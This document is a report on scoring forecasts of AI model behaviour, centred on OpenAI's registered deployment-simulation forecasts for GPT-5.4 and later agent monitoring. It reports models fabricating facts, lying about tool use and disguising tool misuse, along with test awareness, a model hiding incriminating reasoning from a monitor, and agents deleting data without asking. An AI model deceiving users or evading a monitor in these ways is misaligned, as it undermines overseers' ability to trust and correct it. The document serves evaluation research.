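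The choice of formula also affects what a forecaster should write. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 60% chance that the rate will be 10 per 100,000 and a 40% chance that it will be 90 per 100,000. It should write the average, 42, to minimize the expected log-likelihood penalty, but about 24 to minimize the expected ratio error. Both forecasts are honest, but if the judge chooses the formula after collecting forecasts, some forecasters would be scored with a different formula from the one they had in mind.

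Neither formula handles zeros well. If Alder bases its forecast on a sample with no bad replies, a forecast of zero earns an infinite penalty if even one later reply is bad. Williams and colleagues handled this with Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K cases in N replies into a rate of (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). Zero cases in 100,000 becomes roughly 0.5 per 100,000. If a later sample of the same size contains one case, the ratio error is 3, so ratios for very rare behaviors mean little without the counts.

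### Forecasts with a range

For a test score, a developer might give a range instead of a single number. Suppose Alder is 80% sure that its model will get between 60% and 70% of a set of tax questions right. A judge who only checked whether the result fell inside the range would reward Alder for writing "0% to 100%". Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which charges for width as well as for misses:

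penalty = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the result falls outside it

Here α is the chance the forecaster leaves for a miss, so an 80% range has α = 0.2 and each point by which the result misses the range adds 10 to the penalty. If the model gets 65%, Alder's penalty is 10. If it gets 73%, the penalty is 10 + 3 × 10 = 40. Raising the top of the range by one point adds 1 to the penalty for width but removes 10 whenever the result lies beyond the new top, so it lowers the expected penalty as long as Alder sees more than a 10% chance of that. The best range therefore leaves a 10% chance on each side, as an 80% range should if it reflects what Alder believes.

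Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of making 95% ranges for 100,000 values of an artificial process. With each method, the ranges contained the result about 95% of the time. One method gave the narrowest ranges, with an average width of 3.79, compared with 4.00 for the method based on the true probabilities. But its average penalty was higher, at 10.64 compared with 9.55. Its ranges were narrower on average because they shrank to a single point in the most uncertain cases.

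A forecaster who can give a probability for every possible result can use the continuous ranked probability score. It asks "will the result be at or below this number?" for every number on the scale and adds up the Brier penalties:

penalty = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the result is at or below z, x is the actual result, and the second term is 1 when z is at least x and 0 otherwise. If Alder gives 60% and 70% equal chances and the model scores 70%, F is off by 0.5 across the 10 points between them, so the penalty is 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. If a forecast is a single number, the penalty is its distance from the result, so a rival that forecast 65% would get a penalty of 5. Both penalties are on the same scale, so a judge can compare forecasters who state their uncertainty with forecasters who don't.

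### Comparing with a baseline

A Brier score of 0.10 is poor if the events were nearly certain and excellent if they were coin flips. A skill score takes out some of this by comparing the developer with a baseline that faced the same questions:

skill = 1 − (developer's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse. With developer A as the baseline, B has a skill of 1 − 0.019 ÷ 0.21, or 91%. (A's constant 30% was a lucky choice, because nobody knows the overall frequency in advance. Brier's own example also had rain on three occasions out of ten, and a constant forecast of 20% would have done only slightly worse than 30%.)

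The skill depends heavily on which baseline the judge picks. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, which had an average ranked probability penalty of 0.138 degrees. Using the long-run distribution of temperatures as the forecast every year gave a penalty of 0.22. A simple forecast from the previous summer's temperature did better, at 0.18, because summers were getting warmer. The same forecasts had a skill of 37% against the first baseline and 23% against the second. Similarly, a developer whose models misbehave a little less with each release could look skillful if the judge used an average over old models as the baseline instead of the latest model.

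Skill scores are also generally improper, even when they are built from a proper score, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. The baseline's score varies with the outcomes, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others and can reward a forecaster for reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. Murphy showed that, for the Brier score, this advantage shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. With ten or twenty forecasts, subtracting the baseline's score is safer than dividing by it. Alder can't influence the baseline's score, so subtracting it keeps the Brier score proper.

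### How many forecasts does it take to rule out luck?

Someone picking three of the ten behaviors at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of choosing the three that occurred, so developer B's lead over A is hard to attribute to luck. In practice, most leads will be much smaller.

Suppose Alder knows the true probability of every event, and a rival's forecasts are typically off by an amount δ. Alder's expected lead in Brier score is then δ², by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Luck blurs the lead. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a study of forecasting contests, shows that the standard deviation of the difference between two average Brier scores is less than δ ÷ √N, where δ is the typical gap between the two sets of forecasts and N is the number of forecasts. This assumes that the events are independent. For the expected lead to be at least two standard deviations,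 a common standard for ruling out chance,

δ² ≥ 2δ ÷ √N, so N ≥ 4 ÷ δ²

| Rival's typical error | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | about 45 |
| 20 percentage points | 100 |
| 10 percentage points | 400 |

These figures are for events near 50%, where luck matters most. For events that happen about 10% of the time, detecting an error of 10 points takes roughly 144 forecasts instead of 400. Even with this many forecasts, Alder would clear the bar only about half the time, because its actual lead is as likely to fall below the expected lead as above it. To clear it 80% of the time, Alder would need about twice as many forecasts. With ten batches, Chan's procedure could identify a very poor forecaster but couldn't distinguish a good one from a fairly good one.

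Weather forecasting shows the same difficulty. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) compared nearly 22 months of the U.S. National Weather Service's rain forecasts for Queens, New York, made one to seven days ahead. A forecast made a day later uses newer information and should be better, but the improvement was statistically significant only for forecasts two, three, four and six days ahead.

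Rate forecasts also have this problem, even though each rate comes from many replies. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 replies after GPT-5.4's release, which was enough to measure the rates well. But they compared their forecasts with a baseline on only 20 categories of misbehavior, so they had only 20 observations for that comparison. They took the difference in penalty for each category and tested how easily chance could produce the average difference if each one were equally likely to favor either side. To do this, they reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination, more than a million in all, and counted how many gave an average at least as favorable to their method as the real one.

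### Related tests don't count separately

All these calculations are too optimistic if results are correlated across batches. Suppose Alder's model invents tax rules because training has given it a habit of answering confidently even when it lacks the facts. It will probably do so in the inheritance batch, the Spanish batch and most of the others, and a forecaster who has noticed the habit will get most of the batches right. But a forecaster who made the same guess for every batch would also get most of them right, or most wrong.

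If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then N results tell the judge about as much as

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty tests are worth about three. Adding more tests of the same kind barely helps, since even a thousand would be worth less than three and a half. A regulator would learn more by testing unrelated behaviors, or by scoring the same developer on several models over the years.

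Correlation also makes gambling attractive when only the best forecaster wins. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a late change in training has cured the model's habit. If it has, the model passes all ten batches, and otherwise it fails them all. An honest forecaster writes 50% ten times and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler writes 100% ten times and gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a forecasting contest on events in 2022, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the chance that each was correct. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to be lucky every time. A judge can also remove much of the temptation by reporting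 each developer's average score and giving no prize for first place.

### When underestimating is worse

The exaggeration that Chan feared from heavier penalties for underestimates is easy to calculate. Suppose a regulator multiplies the Brier penalty by w whenever the dangerous behavior occurs. A forecaster who believes the probability is q will then get the best expected score by writing

p = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

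With w = 5, a developer who thinks the probability is 10% should report 36%. If every developer did this calculation, the regulator could reverse it and recover the 10%. But some developers will report what they believe, and the regulator can't tell which developers did the calculation.

Besides grading the written reasoning, Chan suggests penalizing developers that consistently overestimate across several prediction evaluations. This could work where the exaggeration is large. If a developer says 36% for each of twenty independent behaviors that actually have a 10% chance, its forecasts imply that about seven will occur, when the expected number is two. Smaller exaggerations would take many more forecasts to detect. Grading the reasoning doesn't require a long record, but it relies on a judge's opinion, which a scoring formula was supposed to make unnecessary, and a developer can write a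 persuasive case for an inflated number.

A properly weighted rule avoids creating the incentive. Gneiting and Raftery present a result that makes this possible. Imagine a regulator who acts whenever the forecast probability is above some threshold. If missing a real danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 5%. Every threshold corresponds to such a ratio, and a proper score for yes-or-no events adds up the harm from the resulting mistakes over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, and the logarithmic score gives extra weight to those near 0% and 100%. A judge can choose other weights, and the score stays strictly proper as long as every interval between 0% and 100% gets some weight.

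For example, thresholds below 20% could count ten times as much as they do in the Brier score, with the rest weighted as usual. If a behavior occurs after a forecast of 2%, the penalty rises from 0.96 to 3.84. If a behavior doesn't occur after a forecast of 30%, the penalty also rises, from 0.09 to 0.45, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. Underestimates can still carry a larger penalty than overestimates. If the true chance is 20%, forecasting 10% adds ten times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 30%.

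The same approach can correct the log-likelihood's harsher treatment of overestimated rates. One suitable formula is

penalty = (observed rate ÷ forecast) + ln(forecast)

Under this score, forecasters still minimize their expected penalty by honestly reporting the rate they expect on average. But underestimating a rate tenfold is now penalized 4.8 times as heavily as overestimating it tenfold, and the penalty no longer depends on how common the behavior is. The score is also noisier, because a few unexpected cases of a very rare behavior can produce an enormous penalty.

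Within the score, weights of this kind solve the problem Chan described, but they can't stop a developer from misstating its forecasts for an outside reward, such as permission to release a model. A regulator may not need the weights. It could grade developers with an ordinary proper score and account for some errors being worse than others in its own decision, by acting on a 5% chance of serious harm instead of waiting for 50%.

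## How did OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 turn out?

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.4 Thinking is the most complete real example of a developer registering forecasts about its own model and publishing how accurate they were. Many of the forecasts were close, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking.

### Deployment simulation

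Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It reuses conversations that people had with the previous model.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and delete everything after each one.
2. GPT-5.4, still unreleased, writes the next reply.
3. A third model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply for 20 types of misbehavior.
4. The share of replies marked for a type becomes the forecast for that type.
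5. After the release, the same grader marks a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If Alder used this method on its tax model, it would take last month's tax questions, have the new model answer them, and count the rules it invented. Nobody would have to write test questions or guess what users might ask.

Eleven of the 20 types are content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly involve deceiving the user, for example by inventing the output of a tool or presenting something as true when the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't. For these nine, the grader reads the reasoning as well as the reply.

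The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses how users would respond to the new model. Early trials with several replies didn't noticeably improve the estimates. The forecasts also describe only part of the model's use, because the data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, outside software that calls the model, and conversations with attached files.

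### What the researchers registered

They lodged their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research. It set a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release and stated three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed the same as GPT-5.2's.
- They would be more accurate than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
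- No new type of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

The second comparison covered only the nine types for which Challenging Prompts had scores. Those scores aren't rates of misbehavior in ordinary use, so the researchers converted them to rates. For each type, they fitted a line on a logarithmic scale relating three earlier models' scores to their real rates, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. Each line used only three points, and some of the estimates were poor. For instance, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

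### Three versions of the result

The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, leaving the categories, window, hypotheses and scoring formula unchanged. The window had closed more than three weeks earlier. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, but the replies were already on OpenAI's systems, so readers have to take their word for it.

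The paper places the March 6 registration before the release, but Vice's *Everything We Know About OpenAI’s New GPT-5.4 Thinking Model* (2026) gives March 5 as the release date. The paper also counts its own window, March 12 to 26, from March 5. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy, which hardly matters because registration still came six days before the window opened.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both in the baselines. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts in the registration as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The paper reports the results at all three stages. In the next table, "difference" is the forecasts' average log-likelihood penalty minus the baseline's, per 100,000 replies, so a negative number favors the forecasts. The p-value comes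 from the sign-reversal test described earlier, and a lower value is stronger evidence that the difference isn't due to luck.

| Stage | Against GPT-5.2's rates: categories won | Difference | p-value | Against Challenging Prompts: categories won | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
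| April 20 forecasts, baselines corrected | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts appeared to beat GPT-5.2's rates, but the whole lead came from a miscopied number. Fabricated facts occurred at 322.3 per 100,000, so the miscopied baseline of 74 incurs a penalty about 221 higher than the correct baseline of 267.7. Averaged over 20 categories, that adds 11 points, which is the full difference between −7.8 and +3.2. The researchers corrected the error even though it had favored their method.

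### Did the forecasts beat the baselines?

The results did not support the first hypothesis, which was registered as the primary one. The forecasts beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but their average penalty was slightly worse.

The forecasts beat the Challenging Prompts estimates on average. Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmation, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Challenging Prompts was also easy to beat. When the published penalties for the nine categories are added up, the forecasts beat it by 55 per 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.2's old rates would have beaten it by 52. Still, OpenAI says it uses Challenging Prompts in launch decisions, so a better way to estimate rates has practical value.

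The third hypothesis held up, since an automated search of the real conversations found no new type of misbehavior. A type occurring at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The researchers assumed that their search would catch anything appearing at least ten times, but they had little evidence for this. The only new type they knew of from the whole GPT-5 series was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search found it when the researchers later tested a simulated release of that model. However, calculator hacking was fairly common and so relatively easy to find.

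OpenAI reports two other figures that make its forecasts look better than the comparison with GPT-5.2 does. Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the outcomes on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some types of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, which anyone with the old rates would know. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the outcomes of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI also reports a median ratio error of 1.5 for its forecasts across the series. On GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the median was about 1.5 for both the forecasts and GPT-5.2's rates.

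### Calculator hacking, and what dominates the average

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, down from 11.0 with GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and the rate rose instead of falling.

To see what this did to the score, take the log-likelihood formula and subtract the baseline's penalty from the forecast's. For rates this small, the difference per 100,000 replies is very nearly

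actual × ln(baseline ÷ forecast) − (baseline − forecast)

with all three rates per 100,000. For calculator hacking this gives 35.2 × ln(11.0 ÷ 1.7) − (11.0 − 1.7) = 65.7 − 9.3 = 56.4. The paper's figure is 57.0, and rounding in the published rates explains the gap. Here is how that compares with some of the other categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast | Actual rate | Difference in penalty |
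|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | +0.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | −0.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| All 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

Lying about tools was the method's best result. The forecast was for the rate to triple, and it did. But the gain from that forecast only canceled the loss on fabricated facts. With those two out of the way, calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. (Dropping it wouldn't have given the forecasts a win, since the other 19 categories still add up to +7.6.)

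The rare and serious categories have little effect on the result. A perfect forecast for extremism would have improved the total by about 4%. The absolute values of all 20 differences sum to about 314, and self-harm, extremism, sexual content involving minors and the encouragement of delusions together contribute about 2 of that. A developer could be badly wrong about all four and still win this comparison by forecasting fabricated facts well.

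The forecasts scored roughly level with GPT-5.2's rates under the registered formula. They would have scored well behind overall under the alternative described earlier, observed rate ÷ forecast + ln(forecast), which gives rare and common categories equal weight. Calculator hacking alone would have put them about 16 points behind, while the other 19 categories combined would have put them about 2 points ahead.

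### Twelve out of thirteen

The most widely repeated result covers the 13 cases where the real rate of a forbidden type of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The other nine come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers simulated long after release. The registered hypotheses also didn't cover the direction of change. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where GPT-5 and its successors all had perfect scores, so the test implied no change and was marked wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 7 of 10. On GPT-5.4 alone, counting small changes as well as large ones, each method got 7 of 9 right.

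Williams and colleagues also point out that in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates than GPT-5.2's rates were. In the nine categories that changed less, the forecasts were closer in only three. Williams and colleagues see large changes as the most important for a release decision, which is reasonable, but looking only at those categories selects the ones where predicting no change was badly wrong.

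Someone deciding whether to release a model can't know in advance which rates will change, so they can only look for large changes in the forecasts. In the published figures, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. In five of those eight, the rate moved in the predicted direction. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was a large drop but the rate rose. That is much less accurate than the paper's own count of 12 out of 13, and probably closer to what a regulator would experience. The comparison is a little harsh on the method, because the paper's count compares one simulation with another, so any error common to both cancels out.

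### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI had published some forecasts in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. The card gave simulated rates for the eleven types of forbidden content and described the release as "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behavior. By the paper's later figures, calculator hacking and lying about tools both roughly tripled, and extremism rose about fivefold from a very low level.

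The real rate was higher than the card's forecast for ten of the eleven types, although OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower because of its other safeguards. For emotional reliance, in which the model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself, the forecast was 9.6 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 32.1. OpenAI correctly forecast the direction of change for four of the eleven types. These comparisons are rough because the card and the paper give different rates even for GPT-5.2 (59.5 and 88.7 for sexual content, for example), so their measurements can't be quite the same.

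OpenAI's June announcement presented the results more favorably than the paper did. It called the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without saying that the researchers had replaced them more than six weeks after the release. The paper explains the replacement and uses the more careful term "outcome-blinded". The announcement also described the method as substantially better than both baselines for large changes, but didn't mention that it had failed to beat GPT-5.2's rates over all 20 categories, the main comparison the researchers had registered. The Decoder repeated the strongest number in its summary, saying that the simulation had predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time.

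OpenAI disclosed the result in the paper, which lists every forecast and outcome, as well as the embarrassing correction, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. But someone who read only the announcement would think the registered test had succeeded.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things than they asked the old one, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one, for instance in how the model's tools behave. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, starting from users' real conversations with it. If the simulated setting matched the real one perfectly, this second simulation would reproduce the real rates.

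The forecasts were often wrong, and the worst errors came mainly from the test setting. If that setting had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest ratio error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so one would expect an unrealistic setting to distort it.

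This is encouraging for the method, because it is easier for engineers to make a simulation more realistic than to foresee what users will do. However, the experiment tested only a step between two fairly similar models. If a release adds a major new ability, people may start using the model in ways that don't appear in the old conversations.

The date of the conversations matters too. The researchers had sampled GPT-5.2's traffic over a long period to get broad coverage. They later found that, for a typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did between successive models. OpenAI had adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, which complicates the comparison. Taken at face value, the finding suggests using only the most recent conversations. It also makes a model's misbehavior rate a less definite forecasting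 target, because the rate depends on which two weeks the judge measures.

### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognize, and GPT-5.2 labeled nearly all of them correctly. Simulated conversations should look more natural because they begin with real users' messages. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In the real conversations it mislabeled, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

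The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or graded.

| Sign in GPT-5.2's reasoning | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasons about how it is graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

These large differences are the best argument for the method. But the measurement used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. It also covered ordinary chat, where the model mostly writes replies and doesn't act on files or other systems that a simulation would need to imitate.

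### Forecasting from public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations. To test whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies. The conversations were years old and came from much weaker models, and OpenAI says in a companion post that there was "little reason to assume this would work".

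The WildChat simulation worked fairly well. Its average ratio error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. It correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, so the researchers also tested hiding it from the grader. For the deceptive behaviors, the average error rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain.

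An auditor with access to a model and a public set of conversations could therefore make rough forecasts and publish them before the developer does. These could also serve as a baseline for the developer's forecasts. But WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, and nobody has shown that it works for other companies' models.

### A test of measurement more than insight

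Deployment simulation makes forecasts by running the model, whereas Chan's procedure doesn't let forecasters run the test on it. To forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often, OpenAI's researchers had it write replies and counted the lies. They didn't work this out from its training. Anyone with the same conversations, the same grader and access to the model could have made the same forecast without knowing anything about how OpenAI built it.

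A good score therefore shows mainly that the sample of conversations was representative and the simulated setting was realistic. A company that can accurately measure its model's behavior before release is still safer than one that can't, even if it can't explain that behavior. But Hubinger worried about a model that behaves well until conditions change, and a simulation built from last month's conversations can only measure how the model behaves under the conditions at that time.

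It is also hard to tell from a bad score how well a developer understands its model. The calculator-hacking error came mostly from the software around the model. It shows that OpenAI hadn't reproduced its own product closely enough, which is a failing in a forecaster, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company understood why the model behaved that way. A judge could test that by asking the researchers to predict the simulation's results before running it, but they registered no forecasts of that kind.

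### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on April 23, two days after the researchers first looked at GPT-5.4's outcomes. The card included simulated rates for ChatGPT, such as about 56 per 100,000 for harassment, and described the method's weaknesses more openly. It called the simulation experimental, warned of "significant biases", and put GPT-5.4's real rates next to simulated ones to show the size of the error. It also said that an apparent increase in fabricated facts might not be real, because removing personal details from the conversations could have misled the grader.

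In the same card, OpenAI extended the method to its employees' use of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. Agents are harder to simulate because what they do next depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the forecast is meant to warn of, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues found that, at first, a judge model shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

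By September, the focus had moved further toward agents. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each complete the last step of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed this drop of roughly half among the most important safety facts about the launch.

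There are two reasons to treat that result with caution. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so simulation did not match reality as closely on this measure as it had for GPT-5.2 in chat. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown such awareness, which partly addresses this concern. Second, the monitor judged misbehavior by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. The monitor could therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehavior, which would explain some of the drop in flags.

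Outcomes after release could partly settle this. OpenAI monitors its employees' use of Astra, so it could check whether serious flags became half as common once they switched models, although people may give a stronger model different work. GPT-5.5's ChatGPT forecasts would be simpler to check, because the same graders could run on real replies, as they did for GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published either comparison. The research paper shows forecasts for GPT-5.5's internal use without the outcomes, and GPT-5.4 remains the only model for which OpenAI has both registered forecasts and published the outcomes.

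## How well can a model's results be predicted without running the tests?

OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's misbehavior by running the model on old conversations. Chan's procedure doesn't allow that, so its forecasters need another way to predict the results. The test is informative only if its results are neither trivial nor impossible to predict. Scores on well-known benchmarks look too easy to predict, while on some kinds of behavior every method in a recent comparison did poorly.

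### GPT-4's registered forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two early forecasts of capability, both made from much smaller models. One was a forecast of GPT-4's loss, which is the average logarithmic penalty a model earns when it predicts the next token of a text. Shortly after training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of the smaller models:

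L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, and c is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much computing power is used. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls toward the floor as C grows. Suppose three small models have losses of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2, and each used ten times as much computing power as the one before. The drop halves each time, so the next model should get 1.1, and the floor is 1.0. OpenAI's smaller models had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, so it had to extend its curve by at least four tenfold steps. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the training data.

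The other forecast was for the average logarithm of the model's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI registered the forecast before training ended, using only information from before training began. This measure shows progress that an ordinary score would miss. If a model goes from solving a problem in 1% of attempts to solving it in 10%, the logarithm rises from -4.6 to -2.3, even though the model still usually fails.

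OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It plotted the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because the method only works on problems that every model solves at least occasionally. The forecasts therefore couldn't warn of an ability that small models lack altogether, which is the warning a regulator would most want.

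OpenAI also reported a case where extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company said it planned to register forecasts "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped that others would do the same. Three years later, it registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, but they were about misbehavior, and it made them after training the model.

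### How often do task scores follow a smooth curve?

OpenAI chose loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures. Scores on ordinary tasks are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study that tested models of various sizes on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores improved along a simple curve as the models got better at predicting text. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy or showed no trend.

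The trend for a task could also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another. The two studies used some of the same training text but differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices.

A developer can probably do better than 39%. Lourie and colleagues attribute the difficulty to current practice and say better techniques might overcome it. A developer can also keep its own methods constant, which someone comparing published studies can't do. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* found that a formula with only two adjustable numbers accurately described how task accuracy rose with the training budget in models with up to 17 billion parameters, all trained with the same ratio of text to parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments*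 (2026), a review of this research, describes a similar finding that models with the same loss had similar capabilities as long as their training data stayed the same, even if their designs differed. It also concludes that well-chosen measures remove some but not all of the irregularity.

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, has registered forecasts of this kind. The model card for its *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026) reports that Marin predicted the final loss of the largest model in the same series to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the computing power used to train that model.

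Marin forecasts benchmark scores in two steps. It first predicts how much probability the model will assign to the right answers, which tends to improve smoothly. It then converts that probability into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other organizations' models. The smaller models' scores stay near chance even while their probabilities improve, so a score can jump suddenly after a long, predictable rise in probability. The card contains no benchmark results to compare with these forecasts.

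*Meta Models* (2026) reports a test on another large Marin run. The paper's forecasts, frozen on August 25, 2026, drew on four smaller runs and on five measurements from the first 4% of the large run. Over the next 14 measurements, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official curve, which used only the smaller runs. Without the five early measurements, the same forecasting method had an error of 0.079, so its advantage came from seeing the start of the run. The run crashed about 15% of the way through, so the forecast of its final loss was not tested.

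All of these forecasts concern the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train their models further to make them useful and well-behaved, and a curve fitted to the earlier stage can't predict the effects of this further training. An accurate forecast of loss is good evidence that a developer has its training process under control, but it doesn't help much in predicting how the finished product will behave with users.

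### Filling in the missing scores

Once a model has taken a few tests, the easiest way to predict its other scores is to look at how other models did. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reported that registered forecasts based on standard benchmarks were reasonably accurate for models released later.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried this on a much wider range of tests. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and had 2,604 results, which filled less than a quarter of the table. Their method, BenchPress, describes each model with two numbers and each benchmark with two numbers. In simplified form, its prediction is

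ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = m₁b₁ + m₂b₂

where the m's belong to the model and the b's to the benchmark. If a model's numbers are 1.0 and 0.5 and a benchmark's are 0.8 and 0.4, the right side is 1.0, which corresponds to a score of 73%. To find the numbers, the computer holds the models' numbers fixed while it adjusts the benchmarks' numbers to fit the known scores, then does the reverse, and repeats.

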